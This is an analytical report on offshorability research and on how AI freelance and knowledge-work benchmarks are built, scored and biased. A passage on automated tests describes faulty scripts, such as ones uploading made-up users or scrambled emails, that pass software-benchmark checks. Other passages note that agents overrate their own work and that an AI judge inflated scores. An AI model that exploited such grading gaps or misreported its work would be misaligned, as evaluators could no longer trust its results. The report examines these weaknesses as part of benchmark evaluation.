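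Blinder and the economist Alan Krueger later tried to measure offshorability with a household survey in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*. Some of their measures relied on workers' accounts of their own jobs, and another relied on professional coders who read the workers' descriptions. Roughly 25% of jobs were offshorable on each measure. Blinder and Krueger judged the coders' measure the most accurate, and found that the jobs of more educated workers were slightly more offshorable.

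Jensen and Kletzer (2005), in *Tradable Services*, used geography instead of judgement to identify which services could be traded. Hairdressers are spread roughly in proportion to population, because people rarely travel far for a haircut. If a service is concentrated in a few cities, those cities must be selling it to the rest of the country, so perhaps they could also sell it abroad. Jensen and Kletzer found that many service industries and occupations looked tradable in this sense. However, laws, licences and language can stop a service sold across state lines from being sold across national borders. The method also draws attention to exports, which Blinder's index leaves out. American firms sell such services abroad as well as buying them.

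### What happened to the jobs

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), Ozimek matched Blinder's 2007 index to census data for 414 occupations. He found no relationship between an occupation's offshoring risk and its job growth over the previous decade, and this held across several versions of the analysis.

Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes more detailed figures from the New York Times. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder called "highly offshorable" and for which Ozimek had data, 15 added jobs and 11 lost them, for a total loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next group, which Blinder called "offshorable", gained more than 1.5 million. There were fewer data entry workers, as Blinder might have expected, but more actuaries.

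The index did predict remote work, though, as the share of people working from home rose most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Ozimek concluded that firms had used the new technology to let Americans work remotely rather than to replace them with people abroad. This would make sense if the work depended on knowing the organisation rather than being in its building, since an employee who moves home keeps her colleagues, her history with the customers and her access to the files.

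Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which makes money from remote hiring, and some of his report is about the advantages of remote work. But the main comparison uses public data and another economist's index, and it is limited more by what it measures than by Upwork's interest in the result.

An occupation can grow while firms offshore some of its work if demand for that work grows faster. Independent research suggests that something like this has happened. Wright (2013) estimated that American offshoring between 2001 and 2007 displaced a meaningful number of workers but created jobs for enough others that the net effect was negligible. Oldenski (2019) found that most American firms that increased their offshoring also hired more people in the United States. Less educated workers and those doing routine tasks were more likely to lose jobs or pay, while highly educated workers gained. Finding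 no relationship with job growth therefore does not rule out job losses for some workers.

Job counts also don't measure any effect on pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *Characteristics of offshorable jobs* argues that the option of hiring abroad can hold wages down even if employers never use it. The decade or two covered by Blinder's forecast is not over yet. Ozimek's data end before the pandemic, when millions of office workers began working from home and their employers learned to manage them remotely. Thier (2022), in *Remote work could be the reason you don't have a job*, reports that the economists Richard Baldwin and Jonathan Dingel expected "telemigrants" abroad to take over some of this work. They also warned that a public relations specialist in Hanoi may not be a perfect substitute for one in Seattle, because social and cultural contexts differ.

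### Do the measures agree?

If Blinder's index predicted job losses poorly, another measure might have done better. The available measures mostly agree on how many jobs are at risk, but they agree much less on which ones.

Blinder and Krueger's three preferred measures agreed between 70% and 80% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two people who each labelled a random quarter of jobs as offshorable would agree on about 62% of jobs (both saying yes on 6% and both saying no on 56%). Blinder also checked his ranking against two others and reports that they corroborated it, "albeit not perfectly".

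Offshorability and routineness are less closely related. The Population Reference Bureau lists the ten occupations that Blinder ranked as most vulnerable to offshoring. Computer programmers are first and data entry keyers second, with actuaries, mathematicians and statisticians further down. Data entry is among the most routine office work, but Costinot, Oldenski and Rauch ranked mathematical occupations as the least routine. A mathematician can work from anywhere, so the job is offshorable by Blinder's definition, but according to the theories of the firm, a company has good reasons to want her nearby.

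In a 2014 paper on job polarisation in 16 European countries, Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons used measures of both routineness and offshorability. Engineers and similar professionals scored above average for offshorability and well below average for routineness. Routineness explained much more of the change in employment than offshorability did. On this evidence, forecasters in 2007 would have done better to use routineness than offshorability.

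Estimates of how much work can be done remotely can also differ because they count different things. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Epoch AI, a research group, later used a language model to label every task in O*NET and found that 34% of tasks could be done remotely. But in only 13% of occupations could all five of the most important tasks be done remotely. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job adequately from home.

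All of these are judgements about what firms could do. Brinatti and colleagues (2021) instead measured what clients did, by counting how often they hired across borders for each occupation on a global freelance platform. Every occupation on the platform was remote, but some were much more offshorable than others, so being able to do a job remotely is not enough to make it highly offshorable.

AI exposure scores seem to resemble offshorability more than routineness. The 2023 estimates of exposure to language models, on their broadest definition, put mathematicians among the occupations with all their tasks exposed. Mathematicians are at the top of both the exposure and offshorability lists for much the same reason, since their work consists of information that can be received and delivered by computer.

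### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Blinder's index resembles exposure scores, and it is one of the few ratings of this kind that can be checked against what happened a decade later. It identified work that technology would change, but not which occupations would shrink. Exposure scores could fail in the same way, especially if firms mostly use AI to help the employees they already have.

Some of what slowed offshoring may not apply to AI. Firms had to find workers abroad, train them and replace the ones who left. One manager at the German company complained that his colleagues had to repeat things to the supplier's team a hundred times. A firm may only have to write an instruction for an AI system once, and can then run as many copies as it likes. The savings may also be larger. A few hours of extra explanation can use up much of the difference in pay between a local and an offshore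 programmer, but AI may be cheap enough that a firm can afford a good deal of explanation.

Other obstacles may be worse for AI than for human suppliers. In the German projects, the supplier's staff could move to the client's offices for a few months, have lunch with the people who had built the old system, and learn things that nobody had written down.

The biggest difference may be that Blinder rated jobs against workers whose abilities were roughly fixed. Capable programmers in India could do about the same work in 2017 as in 2007, though the quality of the connection had changed. AI systems, however, are changing quickly, as the rapid rise in the Remote Labor Index's best score suggests. A decade in which firms offshored less than they could have is therefore weak evidence about how much they will automate in the next one.

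## How are these benchmarks built, and what do they leave out?

The filters benchmark builders apply to freelance projects can raise or lower a score. Mazeika and colleagues list their rules for the Remote Labor Index in an appendix, so readers can examine each one.

### From 64 categories to 240 projects

Upwork sorts freelance work into 64 categories, such as presentation design and project management. Mazeika and colleagues removed the categories that did not suit a standardised test, which left 43 according to the paper's main text and 45 according to its appendix. They then advertised for freelancers in each remaining category and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each.

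The researchers hired 358 freelancers, who supplied 550 projects. The researchers reviewed the brief, input files and finished work for each one, asked for anything missing, and dropped the projects that were still unsuitable. The finished benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories. A few dozen of these came from elsewhere, mostly digital work that the researchers found online and had permission to use.

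Bookkeeping, financial planning and virtual assistance were all eligible, but none is on the paper's list of categories in the finished benchmark. The index includes so much design and animation that it looks more like the work of a design studio than of an ordinary office.

Collecting projects this way probably raised the standard that an AI has to meet. The freelancers chose which samples to sell, and they presumably didn't choose their worst. The researchers also kept only projects in which the freelancer's work would satisfy a reasonable client, so the index leaves out the projects that real freelancers sometimes fail.

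The briefs may have made the work easier, though. Each brief came from the freelancer who had done the project, and although the researchers kept the client's wording where they could, the freelancer already knew what the client turned out to want. The brief may therefore give the AI details that the freelancer had to ask the client for.

### Which way each rule pushes the score

A rule that excludes some work raises the score if AI would do worse on that work than on the rest. Suppose the rules exclude a share *s* of the work the benchmark is meant to represent. If AI passes a proportion *p* of the remaining work and would pass a proportion *q* of the excluded work, its pass rate on all the work would be (1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*. The benchmark therefore overstates the pass rate by *s*(*p* − *q*), or understates it if *q* is larger than *p*.

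Nobody has measured *q* for most of these rules, so the last column of this table is a set of judgements.

| Rule | Example of what it removes | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to be physically present | Local photography | Raises it as a guide to all work, but not as a guide to remote work |
| Most jobs in the category are complete projects | Open-ended contractor roles | Raises it |
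| One freelancer can do the work alone | Project management | Raises it |
| The work doesn't require contact with the client | Tutoring, customer service | Probably raises it |
| The work doesn't require the client's live systems | Testing a client's website | Probably raises it |
| No scraping of small websites or sites that ban bots | Some data collection | Lowers it slightly |
| Judges can assess the result on the spot | Search engine optimisation | Unclear |
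| AI cannot already do much of the category | Content writing | Lowers it |
| Judges can view the result in a web browser | Desktop software | Probably lowers it |

The researchers also report in the appendix that they dropped most legal categories because of concerns about personal information, which could have raised or lowered the score.

The rules against open-ended roles, teamwork and client contact remove the work that, given the theories of the firm, we would expect a stranger to do badly. They would exclude two of the outsourced workers in the appliance company example, the contractor who sits with the finance team and the call centre agent who knows the hotel chain's history. The client rule is less clear-cut because it also excludes customer service, where many enquiries are routine.

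It takes months to find out whether a change to a website improved its search ranking. This delay makes the work hard to grade, but not necessarily hard for an AI, since much of it is editing text. However, slow results often depend on how other people react, as they do when a customer service representative decides which complaint to escalate.

Leaving out content writing is sensible for a test designed to track progress, but it makes the score a worse estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues applied the rule only to whole categories, so they did not remove a project from another category just because a model had solved it.

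The browser rule has a similar effect, because it excludes some software development, another of AI's strengths. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks concentrated too heavily on software, research and writing, and that real freelance work is much more varied. But their comparison counts Upwork's categories without weighting them by number of jobs. They note in the appendix that the jobs are more skewed toward software. A benchmark that sampled Upwork's jobs at random would therefore include more software, and AI would probably score higher on it.

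The rules that removed difficult work could have inflated the original best score of 2.5% by at most 2.5 percentage points, because *q* cannot be less than zero. The rule that removed writing could have lowered the score by more than that. If writing were a tenth of all the work and AI passed on half of it, the score with writing included would have been about 7%. The best score is now 15.8%, so the overstatement could be larger. If half of all freelance work needed a team or a client, and AI failed all of it, the true figure would be about 8%.

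The agents also worked under conditions that could lower the score. The ban on asking questions probably hurt them less than it would hurt a freelancer, because the researchers had already rejected projects with insufficient briefs. The limits on spending and time may have mattered more. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives a maximum budget of $30 per project. The agents in the original paper spent $2.34 on average, and one of the setups stopped them after an hour by default. A client who would otherwise pay hundreds of dollars could afford to let an AI keep trying longer.

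### Upwork's own benchmark

Upwork's researchers built a different test from the same marketplace. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for, each with a fixed price, one delivery and one payment. The researchers left out hourly work because its scope and quality are more ambiguous.

Experienced freelancers then checked whether each post and its attachments contained everything needed to do the job. They rejected jobs that would need substantial follow-up questions, that lacked details about the company, or that required access to something like the administrator's account for an online shop, though an employee would get most of this information and access in the first week.

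For each job, a freelancer wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to be objective and quick to check, ideally within a minute or two. Freelancers were given "Must contain between 90-120 words" as a good example and instructed to avoid terms such as "professional" and "high-quality". A job counts as complete only if the AI's work meets every criterion marked critical or important.

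Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but dropped them because a piece of design work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They asked judges for an overall verdict instead. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria miss things that affect whether a client accepts the work, such as taste, polish and communication. These omissions may matter a great deal, since Andrew Rabinovich, who leads AI at Upwork, says more than 90% of the work on the platform is qualitative, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*.

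The agents received the rubric along with the job post, so they knew how the judges would mark them, while a freelancer bidding for the original job had only the post.

One of Upwork's published sample jobs shows how much this can matter. A start-up that markets doctors' practices wanted a 500-word medical blog post and said it would send the topic and keywords later. The rubric requires a post about obesity with a particular title and calls for a mention of a particular doctor, but the job listing includes none of these details.

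The start-up wanted a writer for more than 45 hours a week and bought one blog post to see whether it and the writer were a good match, but the benchmark includes only that trial post.

Upwork says it chose jobs for its benchmark that agents had a reasonable chance of completing and left out open-ended and complex ones, which it describes as typical of the vast majority of work on the platform. Rabinovich (2025) reports in *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that virtually all the jobs in the benchmark cost less than $500, and that simple jobs of this kind account for less than 6% of the value of work sold through Upwork.

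An earlier version, *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, also selected jobs for feasibility. Terzolo, Yi and colleagues used an automated "Qualification Agent" to assess which jobs were feasible, then checked a subset by hand.

Given these choices, it is unsurprising that AI scored much higher on Upwork's benchmark than on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 passed on 19.6% of the jobs in Upwork's benchmark and 1.7% of the projects in the index, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 19.9% and 0.8%. Grading and tools also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of selection alone. The agents in Upwork's test had no web access or specialised tools, which Yi and colleagues give as one reason to regard their results as conservative. Still, two teams drew on the same marketplace within a few weeks of each other and got results that differed by a factor of ten or more.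 The survey *Work Agents* (2026) recommends reading any benchmark score alongside the tasks and procedures that produced it.

Upwork's benchmark also tests the claim that AI could already do much of the writing on the platform. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51% of the benchmark's 43 writing jobs, GPT-5 14%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4%. Even on these simple jobs, the results support the claim only for Claude Sonnet 4, although a strict rubric may have failed some usable articles.

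### Software work and automatic tests

SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the AI writes code in some tasks, which range from minor bug fixes to a feature worth $32,000. Experienced engineers wrote or checked tests that run the finished software to see whether it works. In other tasks, the AI acts as a manager choosing between several proposals for solving a problem, and its choice is scored against the original manager's.

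The managerial tasks cover only a small part of management, which most freelance benchmarks leave out. By the time the AI sees the proposals, somebody has already noticed the problem, decided it was worth paying to fix, and found people to propose solutions. The coding tasks start at a similar point. Software is also unusually easy to check automatically, which is one reason a high score on SWE-Lancer would be weak evidence of how automatable an accountant's job is.

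Automatic tests can also pass incorrect work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* examined this in APEX-SWE, another software benchmark, where one task is to write a script that uploads a file of user records to online storage. The researchers ran three faulty scripts: one uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, but one extra check, comparing the uploaded rows with the original file, caught them. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an AI could alter content it was supposed to preserve and still pass. Such grading errors raise scores and are most likely where nobody looks at the result.

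Some benchmark builders simplify freelance work to make it easy to grade. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a benchmark that turns job postings into small problems with one objective each, about as hard as an easy or medium programming exercise. Task prices are based on the original postings, with a median of about $250 and a total of about $1.6 million. An AI can therefore "earn" something like the price of a whole job for solving a reduced version of it.

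### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from occupations rather than from a marketplace. They selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then chose the occupations within each sector that earn the most in total and are mostly digital. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its work as digital, with tasks weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations include registered nurses and recreation workers, but the benchmark covers only the work that people in these occupations do at a computer.

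Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Among other checks, someone else from the occupation had to confirm that a colleague in the field could complete the task with the context provided, which is close to asking whether a firm could outsource it.

In one sample task on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to booking the club's accommodation for members and prospective members. The steps and screenshots are supplied in two attached documents, so the concierge only has to turn them into a clear and attractive guide. In a real club, the difficult part might be getting the steps from the colleague who knows them.

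Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, but the researchers note that real workers often have to find out what the task is before they can start. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts. The AI also gets only one attempt at each task.

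GDPval's tasks come from people's own jobs, but because its builders wrote down the context, it has much of the bias one would expect from outsourced work.

GDPval's tasks are ordinary work for the occupation and don't include the specialist projects that firms outsource because they cannot do them themselves. This probably explains part of the large difference between its scores and those on the Remote Labor Index. It also leaves less in GDPval to offset the upward bias. The poster puts the best model's rate of wins and ties at roughly 74%, so GDPval's score could be overstated by far more than the index's maximum of 2.5 points.

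Some features of GDPval instead make jobs look less automatable. The AI had to match highly experienced professionals, who are presumably better than most people doing these jobs. The researchers also used AI models to flag tasks that seemed too simple, such as those that would take about five minutes. Small tasks take up a good part of many people's working days. AI tends to do best on GDPval's shorter tasks, so leaving out the shortest ones probably lowers the score.

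GDPval's public set of 220 tasks covers 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or about 14%. The full set is six times as large and may cover more of them.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* gives a way to judge whether omissions like these are faults. It proposes that benchmark builders report the activity the benchmark represents, the conditions under which the AI works, what the work has to produce for the next person, and how much of that the grading checks. If the grading ignores something that the task or the benchmark's own claims require, the benchmark has an "evaluation gap". If only the wider job would require it, the omission is a "scope boundary", and the score is still valid for what the benchmark claims to measure.

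The paper applies this distinction to a GDPval task in which a federal grant manager has to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving money to an applicant. In a real agency, somebody would have to approve the tool and file a record of the approval. GDPval's builders never claimed to test this, so its absence is a scope boundary. The prompt also required the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric does not check that, which is an evaluation gap. Builders can close a gap like this by adding a line to the rubric, but to cover approval and filing they would have to build a different kind of test.

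### How the four compare

The last column of this table treats each benchmark as an estimate of how much of a whole job AI could do, which is a stronger claim than most of the benchmarks' builders make.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | What it excludes | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past projects that Upwork freelancers sold to the researchers | Teamwork, client contact, open-ended roles, most writing, some software | Too high for work with other people, too low for writing and probably software |
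| Upwork's benchmark | 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for | Hourly, complex and open-ended work, and matters of taste | Too high, although the agents had few tools |
| SWE-Lancer | More than 1,400 paid software tasks from Upwork | Other occupations, and deciding what is worth building | Too high |
| GDPval | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own work | Physical work, conversation, private data, proprietary software and unwritten context | Too high, with small effects the other way |

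### What 43 benchmarks cover

These four benchmarks are more varied than most tests of AI agents. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in the American labour market. It used a language model to match a large sample of the tasks to O*NET's categories. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

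The benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that management work is 88% digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3% of the examples, while architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and gets 0.7%.

The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many of their examples involve getting information or working with computers, which Wang and colleagues estimate account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, respectively, when weighted by their importance to each occupation. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs, but the benchmarks barely test it.

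Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to "methodological convenience". Builders favour fields in which they can easily write instructions and verify the results. Firms look for much the same properties when they outsource, so a benchmark can end up with outsourceable tasks even if its builders never think about outsourcing. Management is a clear example of the work this approach tends to leave out, since most of it happens on a computer but is difficult to specify and slow to check.

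A general impression of AI's abilities formed from many benchmarks will therefore mostly reflect performance on software work, though this does not show that the score on any particular benchmark is too high. Programming skill may help with other work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not supply field-specific knowledge.

GDPval covered the most in the comparison, with 48% of the broad fields of work and 59% of the skills. The Remote Labor Index covered only 22% and 17%, but those figures are based on just nine of its projects, because its builders keep most of them private so that AI models cannot train on them. All these figures are generous in one respect, since a single matching task counts a field as covered.

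## What do the scores show, and why do AI systems fail?

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Progress was slow at first. Scale AI's leaderboard shows Claude Opus 4.5 passing 9 projects and Opus 4.6 passing 10. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 passed 15 projects (6.3%), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 (8.3%) and Claude Fable 5 passed 38 (15.8%).

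Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives a pass rate of 16.1% for Fable 5, which seems to come from an earlier count. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had judged only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 passes, so Fable 5 presumably passed three of the other 22.

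Because so few projects passed, Fable 5's true pass rate could plausibly be between 12% and 21%, if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work. The early successes were also on cheaper projects than average. The six that Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the set's $143,991 total.

The agents tested in July 2026 also had a better set-up. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. The leaderboard includes no older models in this set-up, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise since 2025 comes from the models. But Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8 under similar conditions, which suggests that the model matters a good deal.

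These scores predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody seems to have published index results for those models.

### GDPval and Upwork's benchmark

In GDPval's first results, published in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

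Later announcements are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, gives only Elo ratings from Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Elo ratings rank models against each other, so they don't show how often a model matches a professional. On this version, GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1,494, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and Fable 5 1,760. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts Opus 5 at 1,861. A newer model is not always better at this kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that Astra took about half as many steps per task.

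Newer models also fail more than half the tasks on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a harder test with 122 public tasks based on long professional workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%.

In older results from Upwork's benchmark, published in late 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed about a fifth of the simple jobs. People Managing People reports completion rates from 4% to 68%, a range that probably reflects different models and kinds of work. Upwork also had expert freelancers give the agents feedback and let them try again. VentureBeat reports that this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on sales and marketing jobs from 17% to 31%, and GPT-5's on engineering and architecture jobs from 30% to 50%. On work that needs editorial judgement, such as writing and translation, each round of feedback added up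 to 17 percentage points.

This suggests that testing an AI on a single attempt without feedback understates what it could do in an office, where a colleague can look at a draft. But the people giving feedback spent a lot of extra time, and the agents still did not succeed reliably on every kind of job. With that much human help, the result is closer to assistance than to automation.

### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

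GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but passed only 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Both benchmarks use self-contained tasks with the context supplied, so other differences must explain the large gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, slides, spreadsheets, diagrams | 3D models, drawings, video, audio, graphics, web apps |
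| Judges | Experienced people from the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| What the judges see | Deliverables without labels | The AI's work beside the freelancer's, which serves as the reference |
| What counts as a pass | As good as the professional's work, or better | As good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

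The type of output probably matters most. An AI that writes a memo can reread it, but to check an animation or a game it has to open the file in the right program and watch or play it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, game development and web development. The agents' few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, web data collection and coding interactive charts. They included some logos, so the logo the appliance company wanted might have been among the easier jobs.

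Both benchmarks require work at least as good as a professional's, but the index's standard is harder to meet. One architecture project in the index requires a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, site photos and measurements. A client could reject the whole package because of one bad part. In GDPval, the judge chooses between two deliverables, and appearance can help the AI. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the look of its documents and slides, whereas on the index AI systems often fail because their work looks poor.

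The index's judges compared an "alternative" with a "reference", so unlike GDPval's judges they knew which version was meant to be better, which may have made them stricter. They spent 11.4 minutes on average per evaluation and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems because almost all the work failed, and two judges who each passed a random 2% of it would agree about 96% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every AI deliverable that the judges had passed, which protects against scores that are too high but not scores that are too low.

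### An AI judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opens both deliverables in real programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's pass threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier models roughly matched the human judges' 3.3%. They then ran it on two models that they had not used for this adjustment.

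| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of about 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by about 2.3, but it ranked the models in roughly the right order.

For example, in its bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and operating 3D software is one of the things AI agents do worst. An AI judge therefore shares many of the weaknesses of the agents it grades.

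GDPval also has an automated grader, but OpenAI does not use it to replace expert graders, because the automated grades match the experts' grades less often than the experts' grades match each other. If newer models are better at producing work that looks finished, automated scores could become increasingly inflated.

### What went wrong

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) analysed the judges' written reasons in about 400 evaluations and sorted the faults into four groups. A deliverable could have faults from more than one group.

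| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

Many of these faults would be obvious to a client within a minute. Some, such as empty files and missing parts, look fairly easy to fix, and the newer set-up includes a reviewing agent partly because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The July 2026 update gives examples of newer work but no new percentages. The newer models' animated advertisement for a tree-care company had smoother motion that fitted the voiceover better, and their floor plans were more accurate. But the Center for AI Safety says none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it shows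 would pass as finished work.

None of the four groups covers failures caused by not knowing something about the client. Such failures could hardly appear, because the researchers had checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the project. The judges also saw only the brief, the files and the two deliverables. If an agent had misunderstood a client's unwritten preference, the judges would probably have recorded poor quality or no fault at all.

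So the scores of 2.5% and 15.8% on the index are not good evidence that AI systems lack the unwritten knowledge that an organisation's employees rely on. A high score would not show that they have it, either. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that passed every project might still do worse than people at the types of work they excluded. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reached a similar conclusion for Epoch AI about the index and two other benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but say that high scores would not imply that AI can automate digital professions end to end, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

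The index does test the tacit knowledge of a trade. For example, nobody wrote down how the prongs on the engagement ring should look, and Fable 5 got them wrong. Many of the failures recorded as poor quality may come from a lack of this knowledge.

### Longer projects did not fail more often

The index's projects are long, so small errors might add up. Suppose a project has 17 pieces, each about as hard as a GDPval task, and GPT-5.5 gets each piece right 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get the whole project right about 6% of the time (0.85¹⁷), which is about its score on the index.

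If this were the main explanation, agents would do worse on longer projects. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, and found that pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models still fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. But they can produce digital art or code in minutes when the same work would take a person hours.

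The evidence is thin, since even Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects, spread across several groups. It is still a reason to doubt the "time horizon", a popular way of summarising AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The measure works best if longer tasks are harder for AI, which the Center for AI Safety says is true in coding but not across the variety of work in the index.

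### Tasks taken from employees' jobs

The MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) sampled work differently, starting from the tasks in O*NET. It used GPT-4 to find the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then turned these into scenarios of about 150 words, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

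People with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that each scenario was realistic and representative. They then rated five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

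The models' answers earned at least a 7 in 60% of cases, at least an 8 in 49.7% and a 9 in 27%. These figures include weak and old models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, Mertens and colleagues expect that share to reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

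Success rates varied less between fields than one might expect, from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written part. The rate for arts, design and media was 57.4%. But in late 2025 the best agents failed nearly all of the index's projects, many of them in design, so the models were apparently much better at writing about design than at doing design work.

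Task length made a small difference. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, Mertens and colleagues' estimate implies that it will succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. They compare this with a 2025 study of software and research tasks by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's estimate implies about 34%. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers, while theirs are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills.

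Another, simpler reason may be that the test leaves out the work that makes some tasks longer than others. According to the workers, half of the scenarios would take a person 2.75 hours or more, yet the answer had to fit in 700 words. A person who needs that long to write so little presumably spends much of the time gathering information, which the scenario had already supplied.

The MIT study draws its tasks from employees' jobs, so it avoids the selection that comes from outsourcing. But as in GDPval, every scenario had to contain all the information needed to solve it, which brings back much of the same bias. GPT-5 failed to write enough valid scenarios for only 232 tasks, or about 2% of those that passed the first screening, so it seems almost any office task can be made self-contained if somebody writes down the context. Mertens and colleagues note that supplying this context in a real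 workplace may be difficult or expensive, and that their method leaves out repeated exchanges with other people.

Suppose a customer service representative must choose which of two complaints to escalate. A fair scenario would have to include the history with both customers and the news that the replacement part is failing elsewhere. With that information, most people and most language models would choose correctly.

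## Does AI do worse when the context is not written down?

At work, nobody writes out the histories of two customers for the representative who has to choose between them. Researchers can measure how much this matters by giving an AI the same task with and without the written context.

### The same task with less context

GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts. The short prompts were 42% as long as the originals on average and left out details such as where to find a number in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 struggled in particular to work out the context.

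This was a fairly gentle test, because an agent that doesn't know which file has the number can open them all and find much of what the researchers removed. They tested only GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A professional might also have done worse with the short prompts.

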